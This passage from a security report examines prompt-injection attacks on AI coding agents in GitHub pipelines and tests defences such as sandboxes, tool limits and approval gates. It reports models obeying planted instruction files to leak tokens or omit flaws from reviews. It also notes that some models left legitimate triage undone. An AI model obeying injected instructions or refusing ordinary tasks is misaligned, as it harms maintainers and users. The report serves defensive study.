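OpenAI chose a simpler fix than strengthening the sandbox. The workflow now sends the issue to a model that has no tools for running commands, and the model returns the labels. This stops the attack at the tool-use stage, because an injection can no longer start a program on the runner. An attacker can still try to get an issue mislabelled. OpenAI gave up very little with this change, since choosing labels never required a shell.

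### Two passes of Codex in one workspace

An attack can also pass from one run of an agent to the next through an ordinary folder. In August 2026, Novee Security reported that one run of Codex could leave instructions for the next in a workspace they shared.

Suppose a workflow runs Codex to review a stranger's pull request, then runs it again in the same folder to write a fix. An injection hijacks the first run and makes it save new instructions in the folder. The second run can read those instructions even if it never sees the stranger's text. If they are in an agent instruction file, the harness may load them as trusted guidance.

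Novee's researchers consider this a security flaw, while OpenAI says Codex was behaving as intended. That view is reasonable for a single task, because a coding agent has to change files, and any program that runs later in the same folder will have access to the changes. OpenAI therefore advises running Codex last.

The researchers' view is more convincing when the two passes have different permissions. A maintainer might give the first pass very few permissions because it reads a stranger's text. If that pass can direct the second, the attacker gets the second pass's permissions too, so restricting the first pass achieves little.

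A project can separate the passes by running the second in its own job, with a fresh copy of the repository and only the findings from the first pass. A hijacked first pass can still put an injection in those findings, but the second pass receives it as material to assess rather than as a project instruction file, and the second pass's harness can restrict how it responds.

### Keeping the agent's files out of a release

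The simplest way to protect a release from a poisoned cache is to build it without using a cache. The release job is then slower because it has to download its libraries again, but most projects release far less often than they run tests. Building without a cache would also have interrupted the Cline attack chain.

Turning off the cache only in the publishing workflow might not have stopped Depi's chain. The attacker's file would first have run in a build workflow, whose permissions helped the attacker reach the release process. The rule therefore has to cover every workflow that can create a release, change the release branch or start the publishing job.

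A clean checkout is a fresh copy of a particular commit in an empty folder. It removes anything an agent has left in a workspace, including uncommitted build-script changes and instructions like those in Novee's finding. It would not have stopped Depi's chain, because the malicious file would have come from the cache after the checkout. It also doesn't help if a maintainer has merged the agent's malicious change, since the clean copy will include it.

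Running the agent in a separate job protects a release only if the release job doesn't load anything the agent's job produced. A maintainer can check this by listing everything the release job downloads before it publishes and finding out which workflows can write to each source.

Dividing the release into two jobs also helps. The first installs libraries, runs the project's build scripts and saves the finished package as an artifact. The second uploads the package and runs none of the project's code. Only the second has permission to request an identity token from GitHub, so malicious code in the build can't publish additional versions or other packages. It can still tamper with the package that the second job will upload.

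### Trusted publishing when the release job is compromised

Trusted publishing replaces a stored publishing token with a check at release time. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish the package. During a release, the job gets a short-lived upload credential from npm through the same kind of OIDC exchange used with cloud providers.

This is much safer than a token that stays valid for months. An attacker who takes over a triage job can't find an npm token there, and one who copies the repository's secrets can't use them to publish from another machine. The Cline intruder published with a stored token, which this would have prevented.

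This protection fails if the attacker's code runs inside the release job. As with cloud credentials, any step in the job can request the identity token, so npm can't distinguish the attacker's program from the legitimate publishing step. The attacker may not need the token, because if a poisoned library alters the package during the build, the normal publishing step will upload the altered version.

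The same weakness affects provenance, a signed record of the repository, commit and workflow that produced a package. Provenance lets users detect a package that an attacker uploaded from their own computer with a stolen token. It can't show that the build was free of tampering, because a compromised release job also produces a genuine record.

Attackers have already published malicious packages with valid provenance records. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten malicious versions of one npm package had valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another compromised package whose provenance came from trusted publishing. Users therefore can't treat a valid record as proof that a package is safe. After an attack, investigators can still use the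 record to find which workflow run to examine.

Trusted publishing also relies on npm identifying the right project. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reports a flaw in the system involving slugs, the short names that identify things in web addresses. The exposed packages had 10 million downloads between them. A project can't fix this kind of error in its own workflow, however well it isolates its agents.

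### Human approval in a protected environment

A deployment environment on GitHub is a named group of settings, such as "release", with its own secrets and rules. A job that uses a protected environment must satisfy the rules before it can start or receive those secrets. The maintainer can require approval, as projects can for staged writes, and can also limit the environment to certain branches. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) covers release approvals, trusted publishing and the revocation of stolen credentials.

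The trusted-publishing settings also have to name the environment. If npm accepts any job in the named workflow, an attacker who can alter that workflow might publish from a job that doesn't use the protected environment. If npm also requires the environment's name in the identity token, a job can't publish without approval.

In Depi's chain, this would probably have stopped an unplanned release. The attacker could still have reached the publishing job, but a reviewer would have had to approve the release.

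An attacker who waits for a normal release has a better chance. Suppose a poisoned library is already in the build when the maintainers start one. The reviewer sees the expected version number and the right commit, and approves the release. The malicious code isn't in the commit, so even a careful review of the source wouldn't reveal it.

Approval is more useful after the build than before it, because there is then a finished package to inspect. The project can build the same commit again on a fresh machine without a cache and compare the two packages. If its builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same package, any difference is a reason to stop the release. The comparison would not reveal a malicious change that had already been merged or a compromised library downloaded from its normal source, because both packages would contain it.

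Human approval is practical for a release every few weeks, but a project that publishes a test version every night will probably want to automate those releases. It is safer to publish the nightly version as a separate package, using a workflow that has no authority over the production package. A compromised nightly job can then harm people who install test versions, but it can't publish to users of the production package.

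## How much do these controls stop when tested on live pipelines?

Most published attacks on agents in pipelines are single demonstrations. They show that an attack route existed, but they rarely show what would have happened if the maintainer had changed one setting. Testing that requires running the same attacks repeatedly on a working pipeline and switching on the defences one at a time. Isbarov and colleagues did this with GitInject, a testing framework they published in June 2026 and have since revised, for settings that a maintainer can change in an ordinary workflow. Live tests of stronger isolation are much rarer.

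### How GitInject runs an attack

For each run, GitInject creates a temporary public repository on GitHub and adds a workflow, some project files and the secrets the workflow needs. It opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub starts the workflow as it would for any project, so the agent works on a real runner, with a real token and whatever sandbox its vendor supplies. GitInject then records the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every model call.

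A program decides most outcomes by inspecting the repository, for example by looking for a token in a comment, so an injection can't influence the verdict. Judgment manipulation succeeds when a review leaves something out, so Gemini 3.1 Pro judged those reviews, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand.

The tests covered agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not all of the eleven named attacks make sense for every workflow, so the researchers tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow. They ran each combination five times per model, and the five runs always had the same outcome.

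| Attacker's aim | Combinations tried | Worked on at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Judgment manipulation | 6 | 5 |
| Find private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the model bill | 4 | 4 |

Four of the five successful thefts used an agent instruction file. In the fifth, the injected instructions were in a pull request's description, and Codex posted the repository token in a comment when it ran on GPT-4o mini, an old, small model. The sandbox let Codex read the project's folder, where the checkout action had left a copy of the token. The researchers also tried to steal a token through an issue in three workflows and failed in all three.

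The search for private repositories worked only on Cline, again with GPT-4o mini. Anyone could start that workflow with a comment, and the agent listed the owner's private repositories in a public reply.

The attack that runs up the owner's bill worked on every model tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, which resisted all the other attacks. The attacker fills a pull request's description to GitHub's maximum length and gets the agent to write a very long answer. Each such pull request cost the owner $1.11. Even a refusal cost $0.32, because the harness sends the whole text to the model again at every turn. A sandbox can't prevent this, because the agent is only calling its model, as it normally does. GitHub's default spending limit in Agentic Workflows, $50 a day for each workflow, would stop the attack after about 45 such runs, but honest contributors would then get no reviews either until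 the limit reset.

### The same request by two routes

The route an attack took mattered more than its wording. Leaving out the attack on the bill, and Cline's workflow, the results for each model were:

| Model | Attacks in pull request or issue text | Attacks in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
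| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every request in the text of a pull request or issue but obeyed equivalent requests in an instruction file, which the harness loads as trusted guidance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, refused in all five runs when a pull request's description asked for the model key, but complied in all five when the same request was in the instruction file.

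The researchers also checked whether these results depended on the attacks' exact wording. They had another model reword two of the attacks ten times each and tested the new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions in an instruction file worked, and all 20 in a pull request's description failed.

The judgment manipulation tests also had a control. A pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, and its instruction file told the reviewer to leave that type of code to another team. Claude's review didn't mention the flaw. When the researchers removed the instruction file and reran the review, Claude found the flaw.

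Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, so a model can learn to distrust an instruction file. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, obeyed both files. Because they tested only two such attacks per model, Isbarov and colleagues don't claim a trend. These results also don't show how models released since then would behave.

### What each defence stopped

To test the defences, the researchers ran the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request five times each under every set of defences. They also gave the agents five harmless review tasks, such as finding a real flaw, missing tests or outdated documentation. The last column lists the surviving attacks, inferred from the counts and from how each attack works.

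| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | All |
| Repository token not kept on disk | 6 of 9 | Theft from the Gemini workflow, four judgment manipulations, the attack on the bill |
| Agent's tools restricted | 5 of 9 | Four judgment manipulations, the attack on the bill |
| Instruction files stripped from the pull request | 3 of 9 | Token theft, judgment manipulation and the attack on the bill, all through the description |
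| Those three combined | 2 of 9, with 4 of 5 harmless tasks done | Judgment manipulation and the attack on the bill, both through the description |
| Author filter added | 0 of 9, with 3 of 5 harmless tasks done | None |

Keeping the token off the disk stops the three thefts in which the attacker looks for it there. It doesn't affect the theft from the Gemini workflow, which already had this setting on. In that workflow, the attacker could target the model key that the harness holds.

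Restricting the tools stops all four thefts, because the agent can no longer run the shell commands that read credentials. The token setting therefore added no further protection in this test. It is still worth having, because it doesn't hinder a reviewing agent and works even if the tool list has a gap. The researchers recommend using both as a minimum for any agent that reviews outside contributions.

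Stripping the instruction files removes six attacks, whatever their aim. But vendors decide which files their harnesses trust, and they keep adding more. During the study, the set grew from plain instruction files to include custom commands and tools in other formats. The researchers didn't test these as injection routes, but a filter written for today's files may miss new ones that the next version of a harness loads.

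The two attacks that survive all three defences need only a contributor's text and a model to read it, and a reviewer can't work without either. Manipulating the reviewer's judgment through a description worked only on GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models, so a better model might have stopped this attack even though the settings did not.

The author filter stops every attack because the agent never starts for an outsider. Outside contributors therefore get no automatic review at all, a loss that the score for harmless tasks understates. That score covers only five tasks, so one failure moves it by 20 percentage points, and the difference between four and three is weak evidence.

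### How far the results carry

Five identical results leave a wide margin of error. An attack that fails five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. An attack that works one time in 20 would fail all five attempts in 77% of such tests, and a stranger can easily try it 20 times by opening 20 pull requests.

The attacks also stayed the same when the defences changed. A real attacker who found the token missing from its usual place would look for another credential, but a fixed attack fails. The number of attacks in the table that still succeeded is therefore a minimum. All nine attacks succeeded without any defence, but the researchers chose attacks they already knew to work, so this result doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

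The Claude and Codex review workflows ran on the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, so the fork rule would normally withhold the model key and stop an outsider's attack before the model read anything. The results therefore apply to outsiders only where a project supplies the key in some other way, as the researchers did for Gemini by switching to `pull_request_target`.

Most of the attacks end with a leaked credential or a bad review, and none of the eleven uses a stolen token to reach a second workflow or a release. The defence tests didn't include a credential proxy, an egress allowlist or staged writes.

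Outside GitHub Actions, the researchers tested only one agent, Claude Code, with two attacks. The instruction-file attacks worked on GitLab, another code-hosting service, without changes to the malicious file. On Hugging Face, one of the routes gave a different result than it did on GitHub and GitLab, so a defence tested on one platform may not behave the same way on another.

### Why simulators misjudge pipelines

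Researchers more often test agents in a simulator, which replaces the agent's tools with imitations and infers from the agent's behaviour whether an attack would have succeeded. This is quicker and cheaper than using real runners. To see what simulators miss, Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt ten pipeline attacks in AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Pairing each attack with five models and two agent tasks gave 100 combinations, which they call channels. They could compare 69 of these across all three simulators and a live run.

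Of the 69 channels, 14 worked live. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14, or 71.4%, while InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them.

Simulators miss these attacks because they leave out parts of the real pipeline. For example, an injection might tell the agent to read the token that checkout leaves on the runner. In the simulator, the agent obeys, but no checkout has taken place and the imitation shell returns nothing, so the simulator records a failed attack. On a real runner, the same request returns a working token.

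Details missing from a simulator can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. A simulator without a sandbox may expose a token to the agent that Bubblewrap removes from the shell's environment on a real runner, or let the agent send data to an outside server that the real sandbox blocks.

One discarded attack failed for outsiders because of a small detail in the workflow. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest ideas, and one suggestion was to hide instructions in a failing test's error message, so that an agent assigned to repair the test would move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the agent never started, because the workflow checks a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks. Only people who could already push to the repository could use the attack, but a simulator would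 have reported it as a serious vulnerability open to anyone.

The size of the gap is less certain than its causes. The paper's first version compared live runs with AgentDojo alone and reported that 80 of the 100 channels worked live. Removing 31 channels can't alone reduce 80 successes to 14, so the researchers must also have changed which live results they counted. AgentDojo's miss rate barely changed, from 71.2% to 71.4%, but the new figure is based on only 14 attacks. By the method the paper uses for its other intervals, the true rate could be from about 45% to 88%.

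### Newer models and real attacks

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, tested newer models on attacks that other people had attempted. They searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for instructions hidden from human readers, and found 43 attacks on other people's agents. They gave each attack to five models acting as the kind of agent the attack targeted: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

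Four of the models never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out all or part of eight attacks, or 19%. These were four of the eight attempts to forge an agent's verdict, such as a label, and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted triage agents. These agents run on every new issue, so a project is quite likely to choose a small, cheap model for them.

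This test was also a simulation with imitation tools. But it avoids AgentDojo's most common error, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the model requested the harmful action, whatever the tool would have returned. Each model gave only one response, so the test could miss an attack that needs several steps. A sandbox might also have blocked some of the actions that GPT-5.6 Luna requested. The 19% describes the model's behaviour at the injection stage and is a poor guide to how many secrets would have leaked.

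Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet 5.5 to 16, so the legitimate task went undone as well. A table of blocked attacks would not show these unfinished tasks. An attacker who can't hijack such an agent may still be able to stop it from triaging an issue. Haiku 5.5 refused only once and often completed the task while pointing out the injection.

Removing the hidden text before the model read it stopped every attack. However, this can also remove legitimate instructions, because many projects use hidden comments to instruct their own agents. Only 2% of the hidden text for agents that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, pull requests and comments was malicious. They therefore recommend filtering hidden text by author, which blocks strangers' instructions and keeps the project's own.

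The harness and the task can affect an attack's success as much as the model does. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured attacks hidden in a repository's files. When the user asked the agent to run the tests and a test file contained the injection, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time in Codex with GPT-5.4, but 11.8% of the time with the same model in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. When the user instead asked Codex to fix a bug, the rate fell to 5.0%. A maintainer therefore can't assume that a model's score in one harness holds in another, or for a different task in the same harness.

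Vaughan (2026), summarising the IssueTrojanBench benchmark, writes that the model stopped every attack that failed and the agent framework stopped none. The benchmark used the desktop version of Codex, and Vaughan notes that the command-line version has a mandatory sandbox. The result is a reason for caution about agent frameworks that rely on the model to stop attacks, but it doesn't show that operating-system isolation fails.

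### Testing isolation after a hijack

A more direct way to measure isolation is to assume the injection has worked and run the attacker's command, because a test in which the model refuses the attack doesn't show whether isolation would have stopped it.

In July, Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running containers, tested these controls by setting up the same coding agent in three ways: in a small virtual machine, in NVIDIA's OpenShell process sandbox with an egress allowlist, and in both together. Red Hat based its first attack on Microsoft's research into pipeline agents, but ran the theft directly instead of going through the model.

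| Attack | Virtual machine only | Sandbox with allowlist only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent's secrets to the attacker's server | Secrets leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Use a kernel flaw to alter files outside the container | Contained | Escaped | Contained |

The virtual machine did not prevent the leak, because the secrets were inside it with the agent and its network connection was open. The sandbox also let the agent read the secrets, but its allowlist blocked the connection to the attacker. The sandbox failed in the second attack because it shared a kernel with everything else on the machine, and that kernel had the flaw. Red Hat confirmed the escape by starting a fresh container from the same image and finding the altered file there.

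This is good evidence that the two boundaries fail in different ways, though it comes from a company that sells one of them and recommends using both. The test didn't run in a CI/CD pipeline. More importantly, the allowlist contained only the server that ran the model. A triage agent also has to reach GitHub, and Guan's tests showed that an attacker can get secrets out through GitHub.

Red Hat's second result is relevant to any design that runs an agent and its security controls in containers on one machine, as GitHub Agentic Workflows does by default. Red Hat points out that an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw might alter the security software itself.

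Public tests of Agentic Workflows are scarce. In April 2026, GitHub's *Daily Security Review* (2026) reported no breakouts in the firewall project's own live escape tests. Noma's GitLost attack, the best-documented outside test, relied on an over-permissive workflow and needed no breakout. These tests provide some evidence about the container's strength and about one bad configuration. Nobody appears to have published a study like GitInject for Agentic Workflows, with repeated attacks and each layer switched off in turn. GitHub has asked the community for evaluation methods and attack patterns.

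Maintainers could run such tests on their own agents, but few projects seem to. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 agent projects and found security or safety tests in 95, but only eight had test files specifically for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. Some of the isolation developers specify is also only an instruction to the model. One example in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) tells a reviewing agent to use only read-only commands. A hijacked agent can ignore that instruction unless the harness or the token enforces it.

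### Approval before the agent starts

GitHub can hold a workflow run from an outside contributor until a maintainer approves it. While the run waits, the agent can't leak a key, write a misleading review or spend money. Once approved, the agent has the same permissions and reads the same text as it would have without the approval step. Isbarov and colleagues therefore don't report a success rate for approval in their defence results. They treat it as a different service, in which the project gets automatic reviews only after a person has looked at the contribution.

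That service can still be useful because a maintainer can check the list of changed files for an altered instruction file much faster than doing a full review, and this would catch the most successful attack route in the GitInject tests. Approval makes less sense for issue triage, where it takes about as long as adding the label by hand. GitHub's approval requirement for outside contributors covers pull requests but not issues, so a project that wants a similar check on issues has to build its own.

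Approval works only if the maintainer can see the attack. All 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found were in comments that GitHub's web page doesn't display, usually alongside a plausible bug report. They searched only for hidden text, so attackers may often use visible text too. The harness should first remove hidden text written by outsiders, or the maintainer should read the raw version.

GitHub Agentic Workflows offers a middle option between shutting strangers out and approving every run. By default, it blocks pull requests from forks. For other material, GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the gateway filters items based on whether their authors are trusted and whether the items have been vetted. In March, GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced labels for approved items and a list of blocked users. The agent can start automatically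 and work on trusted material, but it doesn't see a stranger's issue until a maintainer has vetted it. GitHub Next argues that attackers can always reword an injection to get past a content filter, but they can't change who they are as easily.

A project can also let the agent review everything without a person approving each run, but require a person to approve each merge. The agent could still leak a secret in its review.

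Developers who use an agent at a desk commonly approve its commands one by one, but this doesn't work in an unattended pipeline, where nobody is there to answer the prompt. Of the 148 projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* where agents can run privileged commands, 137 have approval or authorisation controls and 103 have some form of sandboxing or isolation. A maintainer who moves such an agent into a pipeline has to either refuse privileged commands or confine them. Switching to automatic approval without a sandbox removes the main control the agent had.
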